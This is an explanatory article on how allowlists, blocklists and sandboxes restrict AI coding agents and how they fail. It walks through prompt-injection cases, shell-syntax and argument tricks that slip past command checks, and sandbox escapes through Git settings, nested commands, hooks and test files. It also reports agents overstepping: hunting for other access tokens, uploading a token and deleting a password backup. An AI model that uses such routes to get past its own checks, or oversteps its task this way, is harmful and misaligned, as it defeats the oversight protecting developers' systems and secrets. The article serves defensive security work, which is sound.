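# Allowlists and blocklists for sandboxing AI agents: how they fail and what to add

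## How lists restrict what an agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, file access and web requests. The main coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor, and programmers give them whole tasks, such as finding a bug, changing the code and running the tests. An agent that can run any command can also delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, so the people who deploy agents commonly restrict them with lists. A blocklist (also called a "denylist" or "blacklist") names forbidden actions and allows all others. An allowlist names permitted actions, and any other action is refused or held for approval.

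Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a small project. The project folder holds the source code, the tests and a configuration file containing a 40-character access token, which lets anyone who has it act as the developer on the company's code-hosting service. The developer permits a few named commands that run the tests, search for text, list files and show the project's history. The agent may also read anything in the folder and fetch pages from three web domains belonging to the code host, a software package library and a documentation site. The agent doesn't need the token to fix the bug, but it can read the token because the file is in the project folder.

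### From the model's proposal to the network

The model only produces text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the command that runs the project's tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, checks that proposal and carries it out. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe this division into model, harness and tools in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. The harness has to stop any dangerous proposal, as Plaskett (2026) points out in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*. A line in the prompt telling the agent to leave the token alone does not stop it. Anthropic notes in its Claude Code documentation that such instructions shape what the model tries but do not change what the harness permits.

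The harness compares a proposed command with a list before running it, so it can check only the command's text. A Claude Code rule is a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text, so `git log` followed by an asterisk covers every variant of the command that shows a project's history in Git, a program that records successive versions of code. Codex instead compares a command's first words with a stored prefix, as OpenAI's *Rules* describes. One line can chain several commands, so both harnesses try to split the line and check each part. Codex does this only for plain chains. If a line contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single unit.

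Chen and Lin define a rule *r* as a function *r*(*c*, *a*) of a command *c* and its arguments *a* that returns true or false. A blocklist stops the command if at least one of its rules returns true. The formula doesn't include the command's effect on the machine, so the check treats two commands that do the same thing under different names as unrelated strings. Anthropic therefore warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and Docker's *Permissions*, the manual page for a similar rule system in Docker's agent, gives much the same warning.

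Agents usually have separate tools for reading and editing files, and the harness checks the path when an agent uses them. This check can go wrong when the path is a symbolic link, which is a file entry that points to another file. Claude Code checks both the link and its target. A rule that permits reading applies only if both match, while a rule that forbids reading applies if either does.

Once the harness has started the test suite, the suite can, like any program, start other programs and open files that are not named in the command. But to open a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can check that request too. A sandbox uses such checks to limit which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, whatever command started it.

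Linux has several mechanisms for this, which use different information to decide what to allow. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents one in which a process first declares which kinds of action the policy covers, such as reading files, writing them or connecting to a port, and then lists the folders and ports for which each is permitted. The kernel refuses any covered action outside those rules. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and no process can remove them afterwards. Another mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls. A seccomp filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, but a file name reaches the kernel as a pointer (the memory address where the name is stored), which the filter cannot follow. The filter can therefore forbid a kind of call altogether but cannot tell the token file from a source file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with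 filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

Products build their sandboxes from such parts. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux it combines seccomp with bubblewrap, which starts a program inside a restricted environment. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but its sandbox is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder and a few other places, but by default they can read most of the machine, including files that store credentials. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for files and web pages run outside it and follow the harness's rules. So a sandbox rule against reading the token file does not stop the built-in reading tool, and a harness rule alone does not stop a script that opens the file itself.

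The two layers can also differ in who controls them. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they cannot override a deny rule administrators have set in the harness, but can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

The last check is on the network address. Landlock can restrict which ports a program connects to, but a port identifies a type of service, not a particular website. To restrict websites, an operator needs an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that can refuse it. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the internet, and its proxy checks each host name against a list that starts empty. Codex keeps the network off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if the user turns on both the network and the proxy, external hosts stay blocked until someone lists them. A plain name matches only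 itself, and a name with a leading wildcard matches its subdomains. The proxy still blocks a listed name if it resolves to a private address inside the company's network. The bug-fixing agent's network list would hold three names.

### Forbidden, permitted and "ask"

In most harnesses, an action that neither list covers goes to a person, who approves or refuses it. For example, if the bug-fixing agent proposes to install a package and the developer has neither permitted nor forbidden that, a prompt appears and the agent waits. The same scheme works for addresses. In a post on how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) gives a sample configuration that permits its own domains and a Microsoft sign-in page, blocks the public text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

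An action can match more than one rule, so every harness needs an order of precedence. The usual order, which Docker's agent follows, is to check forbidding rules first, then permitting rules, and to ask the user about any action that neither covers. Claude Code also checks forbidding rules first, but it checks "ask" rules before permitting ones. Codex applies the strictest rule that matches.

If a developer permitted every Git command and then added an "ask" rule for `git push`, which sends code to a remote server, Claude Code and Codex would prompt before a push. Docker's agent would push without prompting because the broad permission matches first, and someone who moved the same two rules from one product to another could easily miss the change. In all three harnesses, a forbidding rule overrides a permitting one, so developers can't use a permitting rule to make an exception to a ban.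 In Claude Code, for example, a ban on every command of a cloud provider's tool also blocks a harmless listing command that the developer has expressly permitted.

### What happens to an action nobody thought of

No list covers every action, so much depends on how the system treats an unlisted one. A blocklist on its own lets the unlisted action run (default-allow), while an allowlist on its own blocks it (default-deny). Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for default-deny in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They state the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," call it "fail-safe defaults," and credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965.

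The argument rests on how people discover mistakes. In a large system, someone will always give some objects too little thought. If they leave something necessary off an allowlist, the system refuses a legitimate request and a user soon complains. In the bug-fixing job, a developer who forgets to permit the code formatter will find out within minutes. A gap in a blocklist makes the system grant a request it should have refused, and normal use may never reveal it because ordinary users don't look for forbidden routes. A developer who blocks two programs that print files but forgets a third won't find out until something uses the third to print the token.

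That asymmetry applies only to omissions. An allowlist entry that permits more than its author realized is as easy to miss as a gap in a blocklist, because the action runs and nobody complains.

Default-deny also takes effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Products therefore mix their defaults. Claude Code launched with reading permitted and with approval required for writing, commands and network access. Its sandbox allows reading by default and denies writing and network access by default. Docker offers a mode for unattended runs that allows calls it classifies as safe and denies the rest without asking anyone, unless the user's own rules override this. "Ask" is also a kind of default, since it leaves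 the decision on an unforeseen action to whoever is at the keyboard.

The same paper's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. A sandbox that covers only shell commands does not meet this standard by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. When a Claude Code user answers a prompt about a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness typically stores a rule that applies to every later session in that repository, regardless of the agent's task.

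### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into external attackers, misbehaviour by the model, and misuse by the user. Prompt injection is the external attack specific to agents. Someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In the bug-fixing job, the hidden text could be on a page of the documentation site or in a comment in a downloaded package.

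The model can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode divides these failures into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see misalignment in practice, but the post gives examples of the other two from the company's internal incident log. One agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, much as an agent might use a stray token in a project folder. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions.

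Users can do harm through malice or carelessness. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's built-in defences rely heavily on what the user has asked for, and this request came in the user's own prompt.

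This case is the best argument for enforcing limits outside the model. A rule that blocks access to the credentials file or the outside address works the same way whether the request began with an attacker, an overeager model or a deceived employee. However, any action the list permits is also available to all three.

### Why approval by a person weakens

The "ask" category relies on a person to judge each doubtful case, but people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's usage data showed people approving about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

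A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. According to the same post, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. That gap is stronger evidence of inattention, though still indirect, because plans offer more to disagree with.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing human approval with an automated reviewer, which it has since made the default for most plans. The testers had none of their own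 code at stake, so a developer guarding a real production system would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because agents produce long sessions full of similar prompts.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, rather than stopped paying attention. This works only if someone is watching and notices a harmful command before it finishes.

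Fatigue also leads people to add lasting permissions to the lists. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule permitting some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% permit every command, and another 43% permit a programming-language interpreter such as Python to run with any input. The company regards these two kinds of rule as practically equivalent, because an agent can write a program to do nearly anything and pass it to the interpreter. People presumably write such rules to stop the prompts, and each rule approves in advance commands they used to be asked about.

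Chen and Lin conclude that the "ask" category largely turns into a second allowlist, which leaves the blocklist to do most of the restricting. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the real blocklists they tested let through at least some of what they were meant to block.

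## Why blocklists miss harmful commands

A developer who relies on a blocklist to keep the bug-fixing agent from printing the access token has to list every command that can print a file. An attacker who has hidden instructions on the documentation site needs only one command that the developer left out. Even without an attacker, the agent may use a missed command if it tries something else after its first attempt fails. The list can also go out of date, because each newly installed program may add another way to print a file.

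### One effect, many commands

Chen and Lin turn this asymmetry into a definition. To the command *c* and arguments *a* that a rule checks, they add an operation *o*, meaning an effect on the machine, such as deleting a certain file or printing its contents. A list *L* fully blocks *o* if it stops at least one command that performs *o* and also meets this condition for every command on the machine and every possible argument:

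performs(*c*, *a*, *o*) ⇒ blocks(*L*, *c*, *a*)

To block an operation *o* completely, a list must have a rule matching every combination of command and arguments that performs *o*. If even one combination matches no rule, the list blocks *o* incompletely, and Chen and Lin call that command a bypass. They also require that the list stop at least one command that performs *o*, which they take as a sign that whoever wrote the list meant to block *o*. Without this requirement, a list would count as faulty for letting the agent read the project's README file, which nobody meant to prevent.

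One example is a short blocklist from a real project. It protects `.env` files, which commonly hold passwords and access tokens, by blocking the obvious programs for printing a file, such as `cat` and `head`. The list omits `diff`, which prints the lines that differ between two files, so comparing a `.env` file with an empty file prints all the secrets. It also omits `cp`, which can copy a file to the screen instead of to a new file. Both programs are working as documented. `cp` and `cat` have little in common, but both can display the file's contents, which the list was meant to prevent.

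### Testing 1,709 real lists

Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to find such gaps automatically. They collected 1,709 blocklists containing 13,332 rules from public GitHub repositories: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They checked the lists against seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

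ShellSieve gives a language model a command's documentation and prompts it to list which of the seven operations the command could perform on its own, and with what arguments. It then runs each suggestion in a sandbox. To test reading, it puts a random string in a file and checks whether the string appears in the command's output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file is gone. When a suggestion fails, ShellSieve gives the model the error message and lets it try again, up to five times. ShellSieve applies the same procedure to the commands that a list already forbids, to find which operations the list is meant to block. Any unlisted command that performs one of those operations is a bypass.

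Because ShellSieve runs every candidate, the model's mistakes can't inflate the count. The 69.0% to 98.6% range given earlier is across the seven operations, and each rate counts only the lists that tried to block that operation. Lists from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars did best on four of the seven operations, but their rates were still at least about 44%, and there were only 11 such lists. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could afford to run the same search against a particular project's list.

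The rates are lower bounds in one respect, because ShellSieve finds only the bypasses that its model generates and doesn't cover combinations of commands. Chen and Lin also left out network operations, so there is no comparable rate for lists meant to stop an agent from uploading a file.

The standard is harsh in other respects. Missing a single obscure program makes a list incomplete, and the inferred aim may be broader than the real one. Someone who blocks the usual command for deleting folders may have wanted to prevent one common disaster, not every deletion. A missed command also doesn't always run, because some harnesses prompt the user before taking unlisted actions. This helps to the extent that the user still reads the prompts.

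Few other researchers have measured how well deployed policies work. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the mechanism they study and placed only two in this category, one of them Chen and Lin's. None of the papers on isolation tested its own defence against this kind of search for bypasses. Every enforcement mechanism that Rashidi reviewed also assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with the mistakes such an author might make.

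### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. One is that people who write blocklists don't know the missing commands exist. To check this, Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity, using a survey of the programs on Debian Linux machines. For most operations, rarer commands were much more likely to be bypasses. The exception was deletion, where popularity was almost unrelated to the chance of a gap.

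Another explanation is that blocklist authors leave out versatile commands because they need them for other work. The 35 commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as support. The difference is statistically solid, but it doesn't establish the motive, because Chen and Lin added up bypasses across all seven operations. A command that can perform three of them has three chances to get past a list, whatever the author's motive.

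They rejected the remaining explanation, that blocklist authors overlook functions hidden behind a command's apparent purpose. They used short, community-written summaries of what each command usually does as a stand-in for apparent purpose. If hidden functions were the main problem, bypasses should be more common among commands whose summaries don't mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose summaries mention an operation were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of the others. The second group may be much larger, so it could still contain more bypasses in total. But blocklist authors could have found many of the missing commands just by reading the summaries.

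A blocklist is hard to repair even when its author knows which commands are missing. On a standard Debian system, blocking file reading completely means adding 217 commands on average. Blocking file creation takes 98, writing 97 and deletion 54, though blocking permission changes takes only 3. Many of these commands are ordinary tools, so the author would have to either forbid useful work or write rules about particular arguments. The bug-fixing agent needs only a few commands, so its allowlist would be far shorter than a list of every command that can print a file.

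### One command, many spellings

ShellSieve looks for different commands with the same effect. A blocklist can also miss a command that is on it, because the shell, the program that interprets a command line, rewrites the line after the harness checks it and before the command runs. The shell strips quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any nested command and inserts its output.

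Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey that the security company published in June 2026, sorts the resulting bypasses into five types. In four of them the shell reassembles a forbidden command after the check:

- Quotation marks break up the command's name, and the shell removes them.
- A variable takes the place of the spaces between words.
- A nested command produces the forbidden name while the line is running.
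- A decoder turns encoded text back into a command and passes it to a second shell.

The fifth type of trick, decades old like the others, does the same damage with a different program or an unusual option of a permitted one. Chen and Lin measured this problem.

Adversa AI tried them on 11 popular open-source agents and found an exploitable route in ten. That headline number covers several quite different situations.

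| How the agent guards the shell | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares patterns with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five types; opencode let through 16 of 16 test cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Splits the line into words, then compares patterns | Cline, Roo Code | Cline let through 2 of 13 cases with an allowlist and a blocklist, and 8 of 13 with a blocklist alone; Roo Code let through 4 of 18 |
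| Has no automatic check and relies on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing stood in the way once a setting removed the approval step |
| Runs commands in a disposable container, isolated from the rest of the machine | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The container held, but a documented "local" mode switches it off |
| Analyses the line's structure and asks when in doubt | Continue | 0 of 21 cases ran without permission |

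Only the five agents in the first two rows had a pattern check for the tests to bypass. The two results for Cline are the most useful for judging blocklists, because Adversa AI ran the same 13 cases against the same software and changed only the kind of list. The blocklist alone let through four times as many cases as the other configuration. However, 13 cases is a small set, and the testers chose them to be difficult.

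The full attacks also required the model to propose the harmful command and the agent to be running without human approval or outside its container. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in all the live tests, reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but it proposed the same command when the request looked like a routine step in a build file or documentation. Adversa AI did not test closed-source agents such as Claude Code or Cursor.

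Continue did well because it asks for approval whenever it can't determine what a line will do. It splits the line into words much as the shell would, and asks if it finds a variable. It checks nested commands separately, and also asks if any output flows into an interpreter. It refuses a short list of plainly destructive commands outright. These checks lead to more prompts, including for harmless lines such as one that creates a folder named after the current month. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the prompts, and in that mode 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Continue still refused the other six because they matched its list of destructive commands.

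### A blocklist inside an allowlist

Some blocklists sit inside an allowlist, which makes them harder to notice. Claude Code used to approve "read-only" commands by default, including ones that sort text or display manual pages. Several of these commands have options that write files or start other programs, so Anthropic added patterns that rejected the dangerous arguments. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to bypass those patterns, each of which let arbitrary commands run without the user's approval.

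Three of the routes used dangerous features that the patterns didn't cover. Another used a shortened form of an option that Anthropic had blocked, which worked because Git accepts abbreviated option names. A fifth used the text editor `sed`, whose editing language includes an instruction to run a command. In two more, the pattern and the program split the arguments differently, so Claude Code treated a command or an option as a harmless value. The last route exploited the shell's handling of variables and didn't depend on any particular program's options.

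So even for a handful of familiar commands, the blocklist's developers needed to know every option, every abbreviation and every quirk of how each program reads its arguments. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the public record of the flaw from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 on one standard scale and 8.7 on a newer one. It adds that to exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker must get the model to read untrusted content. A web page or a file in the project can supply that content.

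Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.93 by replacing the blocklist of arguments with an allowlist, so an option nobody thought about now leads to a prompt instead of running. The harness must still interpret the command line correctly, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists further problems with this. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) describes an error in reading `sed` commands that let them write to any file on the machine. In February 2026, after the change to an allowlist, OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) reported that Claude Code failed to validate certain combinations of `sed` and another command, which again bypassed its limits on writing files.

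### A system profile that allows by default

A sandbox that the kernel enforces avoids the problem of spelling, but if its policy allows everything by default, it is as open to omissions as any other blocklist. On macOS, Google's coding tool Antigravity confines commands with Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing mechanism, whose profiles can start by either allowing or denying everything. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, found that Antigravity's profile started by allowing everything and then blocked particular operations. A confined process could still attach new file systems. It could also ask the system service that launches applications to start one, and the new application would run outside the sandbox.

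Apple had foreseen part of this, so macOS tags files that a confined process creates, and the launching service refuses to run tagged files. But one type of file system can't store the tag, and the profile didn't forbid attaching a file system of that type. Lisichkin combined the two permitted operations to start a program outside the sandbox. Apple had tightened its rules in 2023 after another researcher found a related escape, but those fixes relied on restrictions that Antigravity's profile didn't impose.

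The attack works only if the user has turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has set commands to run without approval. Google accepted the report as a valid security flaw but downgraded it as difficult to exploit, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reproduce Google's reply in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* and list no fix, although they list fixes for the flaws they found in Cursor and Codex.

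Google's assessment is a reasonable estimate of how often the attack would succeed, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the profile. A repository with hidden instructions is one of the main threats a sandbox for agents is supposed to withstand, and people who turn off approvals depend on the sandbox the most.

Cohen and colleagues, who work for Pillar Security, a company that sells monitoring for such agents, argue that no one can keep a list of forbidden operations complete for a whole operating system. An agent makes this harder because it can retry and combine features that the policy's author considered only separately. Trail of Bits, a security firm with no stake in that dispute, gives compatible advice. Its guide to writing these profiles, *seatbelt sandboxer*, starts from a profile that denies everything and adds what the application needs. Lisichkin warns that developers who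 work this way can spend a week tracing mysterious hangs to a service they forgot to permit, and says that this is why tired developers allow everything by default instead.

### Do blocklists still stop accidents?

Most of these bypasses assume an attacker, but many people keep a blocklist only to guard against accidents. Vaughan argues in *GuardFall and ShellSieve* that Codex's short list of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, is there to catch the model's own mistakes, while the operating-system sandbox confines the agent. A list with this purpose only has to cover the harmful commands that agents tend to produce by mistake, because nobody is searching it for gaps.

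ShellSieve's results lend this some support. For most operations, the missed commands are the rarer ones, and an agent's mistakes are more likely to involve common commands. But the pattern doesn't hold for deletion, the operation that the largest number of lists try to block.

Accidents are frequent enough to be worth preventing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on harmless tasks in 500 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent did something beyond the request. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which were set up to act without asking, did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, so the rates in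 everyday work are probably lower.

A blocklist would have helped little in many of these cases. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only backup of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. The same command could delete the backup and the junk, so blocking it would also have prevented the work the user wanted. To write a rule that protected only the backup, the developer would have needed to foresee that this particular file was at risk.

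The accidents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, are also hard to blocklist. Agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. In up to 53% of runs on system tasks, they changed the working environment in ways the benchmark counts as violations, such as installing packages or switching to another version of the code. Both are normal steps in many programming jobs.

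*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, from February 2024 to March 2026. Only 21 involved prompt injection, while 130 involved a model that took the wrong action, so people are right to worry about accidents. But in 77 reports, rules on the agent's built-in file tools didn't cover shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the reading tool could print it from the shell. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the text of the command and not its effect. These counts overlap, and the reports include demonstrated attacks and reported weaknesses as well as confirmed harm. An agent that is trying to finish its task may also try to get around a refusal by using another command, which makes an accident look more like an attack.

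Zhong and colleagues collected failures, and people would seldom report a disaster that a blocklist prevented, so their data can't show how often blocklists help. The gap that Qu and colleagues found between OpenHands and the other products can't show this either, because it concerns asking the user, not forbidding commands. The missing experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a blocklist and count the damage. The closest is Adversa AI's test of Continue, whose short blocklist still blocked six destructive commands after automatic mode had disabled nearly everything else. But the testers wrote those commands themselves, so the result shows that the list worked as designed, not how often an agent would make such a mistake.

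On this evidence, a short blocklist is worth keeping for commands that the job never needs and that do damage that is hard to reverse. For the bug-fixing agent, these might include commands that delete the user's home folder or overwrite the shared project history on the company's server. Blocking them causes no extra prompts, and because a rule that forbids a command overrides one that permits it, the block still applies if someone later permits too much. The blocklist is useful even if it stops only half of the accidental deletions.

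Secrets are different because an agent that fails to print the token with one command and succeeds with another has disclosed all of it. The developer in the example can cancel the token and issue a new one, but can't undo the disclosure. The developer can keep the two rules against deletion and overwriting, but should move the token out of the project folder instead of trying to list every program that could print it. Having a blocklist is also not a reason to turn off approvals. Adversa AI argues that blocklists do their worst harm when teams trust them and stop checking what the agent runs.

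## Why an approved command or file write can still do harm

An allowlist blocks commands that nobody thought of, but whoever writes it still has to know what each permitted command can do. The bug-fixing agent's test command and history command can both run a program an attacker chose, even though all of its permitted commands look harmless.

### A safe name with unsafe arguments

Codex shipped with a list of commands that its developers considered safe with any arguments, and it ran these outside the sandbox without asking the user. One was `git show`, which displays a saved change to the project. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that Git also lets the caller control the text of this output and send it to a file. `git show` could therefore write any text to any file the user could write to.

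The attack began with instructions hidden in online documentation, which led the agent to overwrite the project's Git settings so that Git would use the attacker's program to compare versions of a file. The next time someone asked Git for a comparison, which developers do routinely, Git ran the attacker's program with all of the user's privileges. The comparison command was also on the safe list. In the demonstration, Codex asked for approval before running an ordinary download command, but not before overwriting the settings. The safe list controlled both the approval prompt and the sandbox, so one wrong entry removed both protections.

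Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the hidden instruction. Fogel replied that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else would stop the attack when it did. OpenAI confirmed a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, paid a bounty and released a fix in version 0.95.0 on February 4, 2026, four weeks after the report. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, says Codex now inspects Git's arguments and any settings passed with them, and asks about every use that isn't read-only. The entry also covers `git log` and lists options that start outside programs, so the gap was wider than the one Fogel used. A rule that permits `git log` followed by any text also permits the dangerous options.

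Nested commands cause a related problem. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the database company Snowflake, splits each line into separate commands. If all of them are on its safe list, it runs the line without asking the user. According to PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, the agent missed one kind of nesting, in which the shell runs an inner command and passes its output to the outer command as a file, so a line starting with a harmless command to print a file could download a script and run it.

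That bypassed the approval step but not the sandbox. To escape the sandbox, the attacker instructed the model to set an option that requests execution outside it. Snowflake had included this option for legitimate commands that need wider access, and relied on the user to approve each use. Because the nested command had already bypassed the approval step, the user never saw a prompt.

The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's attempts. The script could use Cortex Code's stored login, and in the demonstration it stole and then deleted all the tables in a Snowflake account. In one attempt, the main agent warned the user about a malicious command and advised against running it, but one of its subagents had already run it.

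PromptArmor reported the flaw three days after the product's release, and Snowflake fixed it in version 1.0.25 on February 28, 2026. The update installs automatically when the user next starts the program. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the agent can still ask the user for permission to run a command outside the sandbox by default, but users can turn this off.

Cursor had a similar weakness in 2025. In versions before 1.3, nested commands could get past its allowlist (Vulners, *CVE-2025-54131 Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands*). In a comment on PromptArmor's report, published under the same title, Willison (2026) writes that he has seen lists of command patterns in many agent tools and doesn't trust them at all.

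### Permission to edit and run tests

OpenAI and Snowflake could fix these flaws by examining the command line more closely. This doesn't work for a test suite, because the developer may have approved the exact command that starts it.

Gregory, an engineer at the software company Formal, describes this problem in *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*. Formal's developers wanted Claude Code to edit files and run tests without stopping for approval. But a test is a program that can start any other program, so an agent that may edit and run tests can put a forbidden command in a test file and run it. The harness approves both the edit and the test run, and the command line contains nothing unusual.

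Many other development tools work the same way. Code generators run commands written in the source files. A linter, which checks code for likely mistakes, may run code contained in its settings file. Build tools such as `make` run the commands defined in the project's files. Some developers also keep a program running that rebuilds the project whenever a file changes. The agent can then trigger the build commands by saving a file, even if it doesn't have permission to run any command itself.

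The bug-fixing agent has to edit code and run tests, so its short list of allowed commands does little to limit what it can run. If it wrote a test that read the access token, the harness would check only the usual test command. A sandbox would still apply to the test, but the sandbox lets the agent read the project folder, where the token is.

An allowlist may still prevent accidents. Gregory expects a model to use an ordinary download command more often than a contrived route through a build tool, but found no good way to measure the difference. An agent that makes a simple mistake will probably try the forbidden command directly, and the allowlist will stop it. But an attacker can write hidden instructions that tell the agent to go through the build tool instead.

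### When the conditions change around a command

A check can also fail because something changes before the system acts on the result. For example, after a program confirms that a user can write to a file, an attacker might replace the file with a link to another one before the program opens it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Browser agents are vulnerable to changes between planning and acting because a web page can change after the agent has planned a click. Rashidi found only two papers about such gaps in agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap*, used 66 tasks and combined three defences, which reduced the rate of these flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

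The Cursor flaw CVE-2026-22708 involved environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of them sets which program Git uses to display its output. A few commands built into the shell can change these variables, and Cursor's server-side checker treated those commands as safe, so they ran without a prompt even if the user's allowlist was empty.

In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) changed what an approved command did. Hidden instructions first got the agent to set the attacker's program as the one Git uses to display output. The agent then proposed a normally harmless command that lists the project's branches. When the user approved it, Git started the attacker's program. If the command was already on the allowlist, the user saw no prompt.

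In the version without a prompt, the developer had approved the command before the environment changed, perhaps weeks earlier, which left a gap between time of check and time of use. In the version with a prompt, the environment had already changed when the user gave approval, but the prompt showed only the command. To catch either version, a check just before the command ran would have had to cover the environment too, because the command's text hadn't changed.

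Lisichkin also found attacks that needed only one command. They used unusual shell syntax to run code immediately or to add lines to a file that the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. In these attacks, the harness failed to detect what the command did, much as Cortex Code had.

The security company Elttam had already described attacks through environment variables in 2020, but an attacker who could set variables on someone's machine usually had easier ways to do damage. An agent that follows hidden instructions can set them for the attacker.

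Lisichkin reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor's developers acknowledged a "systemic issue" the following month and released a fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its server can't classify a command. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives 2.3 as the fixed version and lists no known exploitation at the time of disclosure. Lisichkin warns that users who rely on predictable allowlists are still at risk after the fix.

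Long-lasting permissions make such gaps longer. Rashidi traces several weaknesses in agents to systems that check authorization once and never again. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. Claude Code's "don't ask again" rules stay in force after the subtask ends.

An action can also happen before the check finishes. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Anthropic has fixed that flaw, which Rashidi confirmed in the US National Vulnerability Database.

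### When another program runs the agent's file

Sandboxes usually let coding agents write inside the project folder, because the agents work there. But other programs on the developer's machine also read that folder, and some of them run what they find there. These programs are usually outside the sandbox.

Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that an agent could escape Cursor's sandbox by writing two files. Claude Code lets users define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the end of the agent's turn. For compatibility, Cursor also read hooks from Claude Code's settings file in the project folder. An agent inside the sandbox could create that file and a script for the hook to run. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the script outside the sandbox without asking the user.

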